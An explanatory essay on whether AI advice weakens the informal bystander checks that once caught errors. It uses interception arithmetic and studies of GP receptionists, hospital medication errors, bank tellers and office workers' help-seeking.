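# AI advice and the informal bystander checks that used to catch errors

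## What an informal bystander check is

An informal bystander check is an unplanned chance for someone to notice an error in a plan and point it out, even though they have no formal duty to review it. Suppose a hiker checking out of a hotel happens to mention the pass she means to cross that day. The clerk, who heard about the pass from another guest the night before, tells her it is under snow, so she takes the valley path instead. Nobody asked the clerk to vet routes, and the clerk would have neglected no duty by saying nothing.

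Many people now make such plans with an AI adviser, a system that recommends what a person should do but leaves the person to do it. Examples include chatbots, navigation apps and diagnostic aids. The advice may give the hiker a better route than she would have found alone, but it may also leave her with no reason to mention the route to anybody. Whether she ends up safer depends on how many bad plans the advice prevents and how many the people around her would have stopped.

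Real cases can look much like the clerk's. Harbitz, Stensland and Gaski (2021), in *Rural general practice staff experiences of patient safety incidents*, interviewed sixteen doctors, nurses and medical secretaries at small Norwegian clinics. One of them described a man of about fifty who rang for a doctor's appointment and said there was no rush. The woman who answered had worked at the clinic for 17 or 18 years and noticed that he was not talking the way he usually did. She booked him into the emergency clinic straight away, and it turned out that he had had a stroke. A medical secretary in the same study stopped an inexperienced temporary doctor from giving a patient a potentially lethal dose of insulin. That case fits the definition less clearly, because experienced staff at clinics with many temporary doctors had made a habit of watching them. The interviewers asked for incidents of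 this sort, so the stories show that such checks happen but not how often.

### Bystanders and assigned reviewers

Formal oversight is review by a person assigned to it, such as the second reader of an X-ray or an officer who must approve a payment. Lawmakers who want people to check machines usually mean formal oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people "to whom human oversight is assigned" can understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. When a system identifies someone remotely by biometrics, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

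The requirements apply from December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the provision. The Act's definition of a "deployer", the party that uses a system and carries duties for it, excludes personal, non-professional use. A hiker who asks a chatbot about a pass is therefore not a deployer. Nobody has to appoint a reviewer for her, so if anyone looks over her plan, it will be somebody like the clerk.

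Bystander checks mostly leave no record, so they can dwindle without anyone deciding to reduce them. By contrast, an organisation can count its assigned reviewers, train them and log what they do, and someone has to approve cutting a reviewer's post.

However, assigning someone to review a system does not make them effective at it. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally supervises a system but lacks the practical capacity to judge it independently. The reviewer may lack time, evidence, expertise or authority. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common this is. A bystander sometimes has what such a reviewer lacks, as when the woman at the Norwegian clinic knew how the caller normally spoke.

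Human reliability analysis, which estimates the odds of human error in nuclear plants and similar settings, helps explain how a passer-by can be useful to someone who has thought about a plan for days. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) distinguish slips from mistakes. An operator who slips understands the situation but presses the wrong button, and the next action is no more likely to go wrong. An operator who makes a mistake has misunderstood the situation and will keep acting wrongly until new information corrects that understanding. The information can come from an alarm, an interruption or a person outside the crew. Whaley and Kelly hold that the source doesn't matter as long as the information is enough to change the operator's understanding. An operator who discounts it or explains it away will still misunderstand the situation.

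The hiker's plan is a mistake in this sense. She can reread her map all morning and still believe that the pass is open.

### Contact, detection, speaking and heeding

Four things have to happen for a bystander to stop a bad plan. The planner, the person who intends to carry out the plan, must meet someone and let the plan come up (contact). That person must see the error (detection) and mention it (speaking). The planner must then believe the warning and act on it (heeding). When all four happen before any harm is done, the result is an interception.

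This division is a way to organize the evidence, not an established model. The established model comes from the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who wanted to explain why witnesses to an emergency so often do nothing. *Empowering bystanders* (2026), a paper on bullying in universities, lists their five steps: the bystander notices that something is happening, interprets it as a problem, takes personal responsibility, decides how to help, and acts. Groups tend to fail at the third step, taking responsibility, because each person assumes that someone else will take charge, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

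All five of those steps fall under detection and speaking. Latané and Darley didn't need a contact step because they began with a witness already on the scene. They didn't need a heeding step either, because a person who has collapsed in the street doesn't have to be persuaded to accept an ambulance. A planner with a bad plan is usually calm and busy, and may well be confident, so she has to come into contact with someone and then be persuaded to heed them.

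AI advice could weaken any of the four steps. The hiker with a route on her phone may never speak to the clerk. The clerk may know less about the passes than clerks once did, because guests have stopped asking. The clerk may also keep quiet on hearing that an app chose the route, assuming that the app has newer information. If the clerk does warn the hiker, she may trust the app instead. Each possibility needs to be tested separately, because a finding about one is weak evidence about the other three.

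### How much bystanders catch

The chance that a given bystander intercepts a bad plan is the product of four chances:

p = c × d × s × h

Here c is the chance of contact, and each later factor is conditional on the one before it. The chance that a person who has heard the plan sees the error is d, the chance that a person who has seen it says so is s, and the chance that a planner who has been told changes course is h. Because the factors multiply, halving any one halves p, and if one is close to zero, p is too, however high the others are. For example, mountain guides may be very likely to see the error in a hiker's plan, but they can't catch it if the hiker never talks to them.

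With n independent bystanders, each with the same p, the share of bad plans that at least one of them intercepts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

As an invented example, suppose contact is 0.6, detection 0.5, speaking 0.7 and heeding 0.6. Then p is 0.126, so one bystander catches about one bad plan in eight, and three such bystanders catch 1 − 0.874³, or 33%. Now suppose the planner consults an AI adviser and talks to people half as often, so contact falls to 0.3 while everything else stays the same. Each bystander then catches 6.3% of bad plans, and three catch 18%.

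The formula's most important assumption is that the bystanders' failures are independent. Under the general rule given by Whaley and Kelly, the chance of two failures together equals the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Simple multiplication is right only when the first failure has no bearing on the second. If all three bystanders got their idea of the pass from the same out-of-date website, their errors are correlated, and in the extreme case three of them catch no more than one does, 12.6%. The formula also treats bystanders as interchangeable, which a hotel clerk and a mountain rescuer plainly are not.

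### The break-even condition

Fewer interceptions need not mean more harm, because the AI adviser may also reduce the number of bad plans that people start with. Harm is the rate of bad plans times the share that nobody catches. In the example, 67 of every 100 bad plans used to go uncaught, and now 82 do. Harm stays the same if the number of bad plans falls to 67/82 of its old level, a cut of about 18%. If the advice cuts bad plans by more than that, people are safer with it despite the lost conversations.

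Write I₀ for the share that bystanders caught before and I₁ for the share they catch afterwards. The cut that AI advice has to deliver is then

(I₀ − I₁) / (1 − I₁)

If the bystanders vanish, I₁ is zero and the required cut is I₀, which is also the most it can be. For example, if bystanders used to catch 5% of bad plans, an adviser that prevents 5% of bad plans makes up for losing all the bystanders. But if bystanders caught 90% and now catch 80%, twice as many bad plans get through, and the adviser has to prevent half of all bad plans to compensate. The required cut therefore depends heavily on how much bystanders really caught, and measurements of that are scarce.

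The condition also assumes that AI advice prevents obvious and subtle errors at the same rate, which may well be false. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that 40 of every 100 bad plans contain an obvious error, which bystanders catch 60% of the time, and 60 contain a subtle one, which they catch 15% of the time. Bystanders catch 33 in all, as before. An adviser that prevents 20 of the plans with obvious errors cuts bad plans by 20%, but the number that get through falls only from 67 to 59, or 12%, because bystanders would have stopped most of those 20 anyway. Advice may also prevent mild and severe errors at different rates. If it prevents many plans that would end in a wet afternoon but few that would end in an avalanche, it will reduce bad plans by a larger percentage than deaths.

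### Automation bias, complacency and deskilling

Worries about what people stop doing once a machine helps them are much older than chatbots. In the classic statement, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in chemical and power plants, with some examples from flight decks. Engineers had automated the routine work and left the operator to watch the system and take over if it failed. Bainbridge argued that this job was nearly impossible. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators will not watch a system closely once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

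The operators' skills also suffer. Manual skill deteriorates without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they retrieve it often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Even advice has this effect, because an operator who follows a computer's instructions "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". Bainbridge called a job "deskilled" if automation had reduced it to monitoring. Researchers now commonly use "deskilling" to mean a person's loss of unaided ability after a machine takes over the practice that maintained it.

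Two related terms come from later experiments with pilots and other users of automated aids. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation against other available evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. A hiker makes an error of commission by walking past a closure sign because the app shows a path, and an error of omission by never thinking of snow because the app gave no warning.

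Researchers had mostly studied automation complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both literatures in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and traced both to how people allocate attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not prevent it. Experts show both tendencies.

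Both works are about the person who uses the machine, and neither covers a third party who only hears that someone else's plan came from one. It is reasonable to expect the hotel clerk to defer to an app much as a pilot defers to an autopilot, but this inference needs its own evidence.

### Two rival claims

One claim about AI advice is that its errors matter less than the loss of the people who would have noticed them. Kasneci and Kasneci argue more generally that the most under-recognised failures of AI systems also weaken the human and institutional mechanisms that would have caught errors. They give no measurements, but other studies have data on parts of the argument. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) found that using a language model for work tasks lowered people's intentions to ask colleagues for help, which could mean less contact with people who might notice errors. *Augmentation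 or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a study of doctors' skill at finding precancerous growths during colonoscopy. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations done without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the clinics could have distorted the result.

The opposing claim is that AI advice prevents more errors than informal bystander checks ever caught. Bystanders can be distracted, tired, badly informed or absent, while an AI adviser is available whenever the planner opens a phone. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes this argument about laboratory safety, using the same arithmetic as the interception formula. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards, an AI system spots 70%, and the two miss hazards independently, only 6%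 get past both, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. For an exhausted researcher on a night shift who spots 50%, adding the AI system cuts the share missed from 50% to 15%.

Radpour assumes that the researcher's own performance stays the same, which contradicts the first claim. But the conclusion would still hold if that performance fell considerably. By the same arithmetic, the researcher's catch rate could fall from 80% to about 33% before the pair missed as many hazards as the researcher used to miss alone.

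This side also has trial evidence, and it is stronger than any yet available for the first claim. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The check improved when AI took over part of the human work, but it was a formal check, with trained readers whose job was to look for cancer.

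The gain can also fail to reach the person meant to benefit. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In it, doctors with access to GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. A planner can ignore good advice from a machine as easily as from a hotel clerk, so an AI adviser's usefulness also depends on whether the planner heeds it.

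Much of the disagreement depends on what the AI system is doing when the error arises. Radpour has in mind an audit layer, a system that reviews work a person has already thought through, and accepts that the most dangerous situation is when people defer uncritically to wrong output. The hiker who asks a chatbot for a route is closer to that situation than to the audit. The plan already contains the blind spots of the chatbot that produced it, so a second opinion has to come from somewhere else.

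## What bystanders caught before AI advice, and what they missed

Before AI advisers, people often got a second opinion from whoever happened to handle or overhear their plans. The most useful studies of such people come from doctors' surgeries, hospital wards and bank counters. None of the studies involved AI advice, although the surgeries had already automated part of their prescribing. Many of the staff had some duty to check, so they are imperfect stand-ins for bystanders like the hotel clerk.

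### Receptionists and repeat prescriptions

A repeat prescription lets a British patient renew a drug without seeing a doctor. About half of all registered patients have one. The patient sends a request, a receptionist finds the drug on a list in the patient's electronic record, the computer prints the prescription and a doctor signs it. Swinglehurst, Greenhalgh and colleagues studied this process at four urban practices for *Receptionist input to quality and safety in repeat prescribing* (2011). Two of the researchers spent 395 hours shadowing staff, including 56 receptionists and administrators and 25 doctors, and asked them to talk through what they were doing.

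The process ran smoothly only if the request matched the list, and more than half of the requests did not. The drug was missing from the list or appeared under another name, the dose was different, or the patient was asking too early or too late. Receptionists then had to work out whether the discrepancy was harmless or a mistake. At Dale, for example, a patient asked for tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug that was not in her record. She had stapled an empty box to the form, which showed that a hospital pharmacy had supplied the drug, so the receptionist printed the prescription for the doctor to sign. Other staff checked when a patient on blood-pressure drugs had last had a reading and whether it was acceptable. Some receptionists said they had to make such checks because doctors did not look at prescriptions thoroughly before signing them.

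One case at Clover comes very close to a pure bystander check. A patient phoned to ask for co-codamol, an opioid painkiller, and the clerk saw a note on her screen about possible overuse. She said she would have to ask the doctor. An administrator working on other records nearby overheard and called across the room that the patient had made an urgent request to the out-of-hours service that weekend. The clerk found nothing about this on the computer, apparently because nobody had scanned the letter yet, and left herself a note to look again later that day. Swinglehurst and colleagues do not record whether the request turned out to be a problem, but the administrator had supplied a relevant fact missing from the computer.

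Practices differed in how staff raised doubts with doctors. Beech's doctors walked through reception on the way to their rooms, so receptionists could ask them in person. Staff there also had a photocopied slip listing common problems, which they often used to suggest what the doctor might do. The doctor's answer helped the receptionist deal with the next similar case. Clover's clerks sent an electronic message to the patient's usual doctor and held the prescription until a reply came. At Elm and Dale, receptionists mostly stuck a post-it note reading "OK to give?" on the prescription.

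Those notes help explain why doctors were often unaware of the work. A receptionist at Elm might have searched through years of old prescriptions before writing a note, but the doctor saw only a three-word question. Elm's doctors rarely came through reception, and staff had learned that some of them disliked being approached. Swinglehurst also says in Queen Mary, University of London's *Research shows GP receptionists are unsung heroes* that patients and some doctors often assume a cleverly programmed computer makes the process safe, which gives those doctors little reason to ask what the receptionists are doing.

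Receptionists also let many problems through. At Beech, they dismissed the computer's warnings about overuse by pressing the return key, and said they would act only if a patient was using more than 175% of the prescribed amount. At Elm, an alert showed that a patient was taking too little olanzapine, an antipsychotic. A receptionist explained that they did nothing about underuse, and typed "aware" to clear the message. Patients who stopped taking a drug altogether rarely came to anyone's attention because they sent no requests.

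Sometimes a person saw the problem and kept quiet. A clerk at Clover had learned on a course that potentially addictive drugs should generally not be on the repeat list. She said her practice often put them there, but she did not feel able to raise it with the doctors.

Swinglehurst and colleagues did not count errors or catches, so their study doesn't show what share of errors were caught. It also doesn't show that the four practices were typical, though receptionists elsewhere do similar work. Ban, Greenfield and colleagues reviewed 29 British studies in *Impact of the clinically oriented roles of a general practice receptionist* (2025). They found receptionists helping with repeat prescriptions, passing on blood test results and deciding which patients a doctor should see first, often without recognition or relevant support. Because 20 of the 29 studies were purely qualitative, the review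 is much better evidence that receptionists do this work than of how much harm it prevents.

### Medication errors in hospital

The best numbers come from an older study of hospital drug errors. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) followed patients in 11 units of two Boston teaching hospitals for six months. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least once a day, asked staff about errors and went through every patient's record. They found 334 errors that injured a patient or could have.

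| Stage | Errors | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the drug | 130 | 63 (48%) |
| Staff copy and verify the order | 40 | 13 (33%) |
| Pharmacy dispenses the drug | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| Nurse gives the drug | 126 | 2 (2%) |
| All stages | 334 | 91 (27%) |

Nurses made 86% of the catches and pharmacists 12%. Of the 63 doctors' errors that somebody stopped, nurses stopped 55.

Errors at the bedside were caught less often mostly because fewer people had a chance to notice them. A doctor's order passed through several people's hands on its way to the patient, and any of them might notice that the dose was wrong. After a nurse drew up the wrong dose, the next step was usually to give it to the patient. Leape and colleagues also note that most nurses worked on their own most of the time, which sometimes led them not to ask for help. Even among wrong doses, staff intercepted 35 of the 50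 that arose when a doctor ordered a drug (70%), but only 2 of the 34 that arose when a nurse gave one (6%).

The researchers' counting method slightly exaggerates the drop. They recorded three errors if a doctor ordered an overdose, the pharmacy dispensed it and a nurse gave it, because each person could have prevented it. So some of the bedside errors are a nurse's failure to catch someone else's error. But the 334 errors came from 264 incidents, so at most 70 can be repeats of this kind. Even if all 70 were bedside errors, excluding them would leave 2 of 56 intercepted at that stage, which is still under 4%.

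Checking orders was part of these nurses' and pharmacists' jobs, so they were not informal bystanders. The hospitals expected nurses to check each drug against the patient's record for allergies, and pharmacists had to do a similar check on their screens. They saw orders routinely and were trained to spot errors. A hotel clerk has none of these advantages, so clerks probably stop far fewer than half of the bad routes that guests plan. Even the hospital staff's objections did not always succeed. Doctors sometimes rebuffed a nurse or pharmacist who questioned an order, and many staff did not know of a workable procedure for taking the matter further.

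### Bank and shop staff

Bank tellers and shop cashiers are more like the clerk, since their main job is to serve the customer. A customer about to pay a fraudster is making the same kind of mistake as the hiker who believes the pass is open.

For *Exposed to Scams* (2019), DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Of all respondents, 53% had engaged with the fraudster, including 23% who lost money and 30% who did not. Among those who engaged, 20% said that a company or agency had intervened or tried to, and some described bank tellers or wire transfer staff doing so. Of the people who reported an intervention, 51% lost nothing, which is roughly one in ten of everyone who engaged.

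DeLiema and colleagues call the 51% promising. However, 57% of everyone who engaged with a fraudster kept their money (30 out of 53), so the 51% alone does not show that stepping in helped. The comparison is probably unfair to the tellers, who tend to meet people who are about to pay, after more skeptical people have dropped out. Measuring the tellers' effect would require knowing how many of their customers would otherwise have paid.

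Among survey respondents who engaged with an offer, those who had nobody to discuss it with were more likely to lose money, and so were those who chose not to discuss it. One respondent avoided a loss after talking to their children, who were fairly sure it was a scam. Isolated people may also differ in other ways, such as having less money, which could explain the link. But fraudsters evidently see outsiders as a threat, since they tell victims not to speak to anyone and coach them on how to answer a teller's questions.

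BankSafe, a training course from AARP, an American organisation for people aged 50 and over, aims to improve these checks. Employees play a teller in filmed scenarios, look for warning signs and decide what to do. In a six-month pilot with 1,816 employees of 82 banks and credit unions, researchers at Virginia Tech compared people who had taken the course with a control group. According to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019), trained employees each saved customers an average of $865, compared with $70 in the control group, and reported more than four times as many suspected cases. In total, the trained group stopped $900,915 from leaving accounts and the control group stopped $54,384.

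A single case may account for much of this. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that one customer in the pilot avoided losing $500,000. Dividing the totals by the averages implies about 1,040 trained employees and 780 untrained ones. If the $500,000 is part of the trained group's total, removing it lowers that group's average from $865 to about $385, which is still more than five times the control group's figure but far less than twelve times.

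There are other reasons for caution. AARP mentions a control group but not random allocation, so keener employees may have ended up in the trained group. A co-author of the evaluation also directs the BankSafe programme. A course about exploitation may also make people more likely to report cases they would once have dealt with quietly, so part of the fourfold rise may be in reporting alone.

The control group is the more useful baseline. Its untrained tellers saved about $70 each in half a year. Together they saved less than four times the $15,000 from a single catch that AARP described. Either untrained tellers stopped very little fraud or they did not report much of what they stopped.

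The $15,000 catch also shows how much work it can take to make someone believe a warning. A woman in her sixties came into a bank branch in Columbus, Ohio, and asked for the money in cash, saying it was to buy her husband a boat. She was visibly shaken and refused a cashier's check. The branch manager, India Pitts, who had taken the BankSafe course, brought her into a private office and asked about the boat. After 20 minutes the woman began to explain that a man posing as a sheriff had said she would be arrested for missing jury duty unless she fed $15,000 into a cryptocurrency machine. He had been waiting for 40 minutes on her phone, which was in her car. Even then she was not quite sure, and only a visit to the local police station settled the matter. A teller with a queue would have found it hard to do what Pitts did.

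### What bystanders get wrong

Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy (2019), in *Safeguarding Older People from Financial Abuse*, surveyed 898 employees of five Irish banks, and 66.5% had at some time suspected that a customer was being financially abused. But staff do not always stop a payment, even when the customer's distress looks obvious afterwards. Marlene Betesh told AARP that she banged on a bank's door at closing time while a caller waited on her phone. She told the staff that she was "a wreck" and could not write, and they filled in the withdrawal slip for her.

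Bystanders can also make things worse. A local who confidently gives wrong directions turns a good plan into a bad one, and the interception formula leaves this out. Let b be the share of plans that are bad, p the chance that a bystander fixes a bad plan and f the chance that a bystander spoils a good one. The bystander's net effect is to reduce the share of bad plans by

b × p − (1 − b) × f

Suppose that 10 of every 100 hikers have a bad plan and that p is 12.6%, as in the earlier invented example. A bystander then fixes about 1.3 plans in every 100. If the same bystander spoils 1% of the 90 good plans, the 0.9 new bad plans cancel most of the benefit, and at 1.4% they cancel all of it. When most plans are sound, even a low rate of bad advice does a lot of damage. The amount of damage depends heavily on the direction of the error, though. If a clerk wrongly says that a pass is closed, the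 hiker misses a good view, but if the clerk wrongly says it is open, she could die.

Staff with discretion can remove a safeguard as well as add one. *Repeat prescribing of medications* (Price, Man and colleagues, 2017) reports on risk assessors' visits to all 48 general practices in the London district of Lambeth. At five, non-clinical staff could override the computer and print a prescription when the patient's medication review was overdue. The assessors gave this one of their highest severity scores. Beech had a milder version of the problem. If a patient asked for a drug from an old prescription, the receptionist restarted it and left the doctor to reverse the decision if necessary. Swinglehurst and colleagues see potential for serious errors in asking doctors to endorse what a receptionist has already done, and a doctor who signs without looking would miss them.

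Ban and colleagues found that patients often saw receptionists as unqualified and obstructive, and some believed that receptionists hid available appointments to protect the doctors. These suspicions do not prove that receptionists behaved this way, and a shortage of appointments explains much of the patients' anger. But suspicion made patients reluctant to tell receptionists about their symptoms, so receptionists had fewer chances to notice when something was wrong with a patient's account.

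The help may also depend on who is asking. Ban and colleagues cite evidence that front-line public employees are more lenient towards people who share their social background. They note that British receptionists are mostly white women, and that nobody has tested for this kind of favouritism in general practice. It could plausibly arise there, because the local knowledge that helps staff catch errors can also reveal a caller's social background. The Clover clerk recognised the co-codamol caller's address as a unit for homeless families. Nothing in the account suggests that this influenced her, and the computer had already flagged possible overuse, but another clerk might have treated the address as a reason for suspicion.

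The break-even condition uses a single average, so it doesn't reflect how much bystanders' help varies from person to person. Suppose bystanders catch 20% of the bad plans of people they like and 5% of the bad plans of people they distrust. An AI adviser that replaced the bystanders entirely would have to prevent 20% of bad plans to leave the first group no worse off, but only 5% for the second, because receptionists and clerks have never helped that group much.

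### Catches that leave no record

All these figures miss some catches, because a successful catch often leaves no record. Leape and colleagues give the example of a doctor who phones in a wrong order. If the nurse objects and the doctor changes the order before the nurse writes it down, the chart shows only a correct order. The researchers thought the true interception rate might be considerably higher than the one they measured.

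Unrecorded catches can make the estimated share of errors that staff intercept much too low. Staff intercepted 63 of the 130 recorded ordering errors, or 48%. If they also made one unrecorded catch for every recorded one, they intercepted 126 of 193 errors, or 65%. An AI adviser that replaced those checks entirely would then have to prevent 65% of ordering errors, rather than 48%, to leave patients equally safe.

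What gets recorded also depends on how people communicate. Clover's clerks knew that their electronic messages became part of the patient's record, and typed detailed accounts. Elm's receptionists used post-it notes. An auditor who read only the patients' records could easily conclude that Clover's staff raised many doubts and Elm's raised hardly any, even though Elm's receptionists were putting in a great deal of effort.

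Missing records can also make bystanders look better than they are. Errors that nobody noticed and that did no visible harm go unrecorded, and including them would lower the interception rate. A survey of people who reported scams leaves out those who never realised they had been cheated. A teller who reports saving a customer $5,000 may have blocked a genuine purchase, or stopped someone who was about to have second thoughts anyway. AARP has stated that about half of exploitation cases come to light because someone saw or heard something before the money left the account. It gives no source, and calculating any such share requires knowing how many cases nobody caught.

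Direct observation would solve part of the problem. The overheard phone call at Clover is known only because a researcher was in the room, but Swinglehurst and colleagues were there to describe the work and did not keep a tally. Leape and colleagues kept one, but relied on charts and on what staff told them afterwards. An observer who sat at a reception desk and logged every doubt staff raised, and whether it proved justified, could produce a usable rate for that desk. The count is most informative if it starts before an AI adviser is introduced, because the old rate cannot be recovered from the files afterwards.

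## Whether people who use AI ask fewer other people

People often reveal their plans when they ask about something else. A hiker who asks a hotel clerk when the bus leaves for the trailhead also tells the clerk roughly where she is going. If she asks her phone instead, she gets the same departure time, but the clerk doesn't learn about her hike.

Studies of office workers and engineers suggest that people now ask AI some of the questions they used to ask each other. None of these studies measured how many errors went uncaught as a result. The clearest measurements of lost contact between people come from studies of two older technologies, smartphones and digital X-rays.

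### What it costs to ask a person

An employee who asks a colleague for help may have to wait until the colleague is free. They also have to admit to not knowing something, possibly in front of a boss, and may feel they owe a favour afterwards. *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, by Chow and colleagues, reviews research on these drawbacks and cites one study in which greater anonymity encouraged employees to seek help sooner. A chatbot answers at once, colleagues don't see the question, and there is no favour to return. The paper also cites Zhai and Qu, who found that people who sought help from AI rather than from colleagues felt less indebted and more independent, which led them to seek more help from AI later.

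Developers build AI assistants for one user, which is partly why nobody else sees the question. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of other people becoming involved with an assistant built for one person. They note that the standard chat format has a single role for a human "user", and that developers train the model to respond to that user. A colleague at the next desk has no part in the conversation unless someone brings them in. The administrator at the Clover surgery who overheard a clerk's phone call could not have heard a question typed into a chatbot.

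### An experiment with office workers

The best evidence that AI use itself makes people less inclined to consult a colleague is Chow and colleagues' experiment with 248 American office workers. All used AI at work at least a few times a week and worked with two or more colleagues on a typical day. Each participant read about ten situations in which they were preparing part of a presentation due that day while a colleague worked on another part. They used AI in about eight of these and worked without it in the other two.

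After each one, participants rated how much they agreed that they would value the colleague's feedback, seek it and actively use it. The average of the three answers was the help-seeking score, from 1 to 5. Across 2,444 ratings, the score was 0.24 points lower with AI, but the size of the drop depended on the task.

| Task | What the participant had to do | Change in score with AI |
|---|---|---|
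| Brainstorming | Think of new products or features | −0.41 |
| Proofing | Improve a draft | −0.26 |
| Reassurance | Decide whether their view of a past project was reasonable | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Search | Find competitors' recent products | −0.12 (not significant) |

The proofing result matters most for bystander checks, since a colleague who reads a draft has a good chance of noticing its errors. Brainstorming matters too, because a colleague can object to an idea before anyone works on it. One participant said they would still value a colleague's help but would need it less, because they could "work with the AI to get what I need" and check its answers.

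AI may still have affected the two tasks with smaller drops, since both estimates pointed downwards and the 475 ratings of work without AI were split across all four tasks. Reassurance scored highest overall, but participants in that situation already doubted themselves. People who feel certain, such as a hiker who is sure that the pass is open, don't look for reassurance.

Scores were also 0.31 points lower when participants used AI privately than when they used it in a workspace that colleagues could see, which makes shared workspaces a possible remedy. About half of the AI situations were private and half were shared. Given the overall drop of 0.24 points, this implies that private use lowered scores by about 0.39 points compared with working without AI, and shared use by about 0.09. The overall figure therefore probably understates the effect of private use, which Chow and colleagues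 describe as the main way people use AI in many organisations.

By contrast, it made no detectable difference whether the AI helped with the task or did most of it, or whether it had access to the company's internal documents. Chow and colleagues suggest that people who feel they have enough help may see little reason to ask for more, however they got it.

They also conclude that ordinary staff are more vulnerable to the effect than managers, because ordinary staff scored about half a point lower. This conclusion is weak because only 21 participants were managers and the comparison covers only the situations with AI, so managers may seek more feedback whether or not they use AI.

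The main limitation is that the experiment measured intentions. Participants had no real colleague to ask or real deadline to meet, and the presentations contained no planted errors for a colleague to find. Average scores for the four tasks stayed between 3.6 and 4, so participants still leaned towards involving the colleague. The data don't show what percentage of conversations would be lost with a drop of 0.24 points. One of the score's three questions asked whether participants would use the feedback once they had it, so the score combines willingness to contact the colleague with willingness to use the feedback.

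### Questions that colleagues no longer hear

Evidence from workplaces points the same way, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect. Yu, Zhang and Wang surveyed service employees in China and found, as Chow and colleagues report, that those who worked more with AI sought less help. The survey linked this to employees' sense that they had the resources to do the job. But people who already need little help may also take to AI more readily, which would produce the same pattern.

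Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Claude had become the first place employees took questions they once asked colleagues. One employee sent it 80–90% of their questions, and another said it had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked them questions less often, but said the junior staff got better answers and learned faster. About half of the staff reported no change in how they worked with their teams.

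The 80–90% figure overstates the drop in questions to colleagues, because the same employee was also asking "way more questions" than before. Suppose someone used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week and now asks 30 in total, 85% of them to Claude. Colleagues still get 4.5 questions, a fall of 55%. If the total rose to 50 and 80% went to Claude, colleagues would get 10, as many as before.

Some of the lost contact may involve work that people know little about. One Anthropic engineer, who normally worked on the parts of software that users never see, surprised the company's designers by building a complex user interface with Claude. The engineer could not have built it alone, so without Claude the designers might have been involved much earlier. The result was apparently good, but a security engineer described a different solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", with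 a flaw that only an experienced person would recognise. People working outside their own field are less likely to have that experience, so they benefit more from having a colleague look at their work.

AI can also bring people together. Another engineer said that building something, arranging meetings about it and revising it used to take a couple of weeks, but that with Claude the same work could fit into a couple of hours, with colleagues in the room giving feedback. Those colleagues would see the plan while it was still easy to change.

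Anthropic's employees are unusual because they work for the company that makes the tool, and they did not answer anonymously. Claude also writes much of their code, so it does more for them than an adviser would. The models they used in August 2025 were much weaker than today's, so people may now take even more of their questions to AI. A later account from the company is consistent with that. Fung, an engineering head, told Fortune (2026) that work on the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had begun to feel lonely because everyone worked so much with their AI agents. The team started holding hackathons and lunches where people program in pairs. Fung said she learned something every time she watched a colleague work.

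There is also some evidence that AI use leads people to seek company. Chow and colleagues cite research by Tang and colleagues, who found that employees who often worked with AI were lonelier but felt a greater need for social contact, which prompted them to help their coworkers more. Employees who offer help may hear about other people's plans, even while telling fewer people about their own.

### Doctors and the quick question to a specialist

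In a "curbside" consultation, a doctor asks a specialist a question in passing, and the specialist answers without seeing the patient. Gwiazdon and Stead (2026), in *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice*, call these consultations ubiquitous in modern medicine. They can work as bystander checks when the specialist notices something the doctor didn't ask about. For example, a specialist who is asked about the dose of an antibiotic may ask why the patient needs an antibiotic at all. However, the specialist knows only what the doctor mentions, and will probably miss an error in any part of the case the doctor leaves out.

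Gwiazdon and Stead also surveyed doctors about how often teams check other resources before they approach a specialist. An AI tool can easily be one of those resources. If its answer seems good enough, the doctor may never ask the specialist.

Doctors use AI for some of the things they would ask of a colleague. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, found that they used language models for second opinions and as an accessible source of reassurance or consultation. They typically worked out their own view first and then used the model to challenge it. One trainee used the model to find diagnoses they had not yet considered, but insisted on not letting it persuade them. Working this way should make the trainees less likely to adopt the model's errors, but no colleague learns about the case this way.

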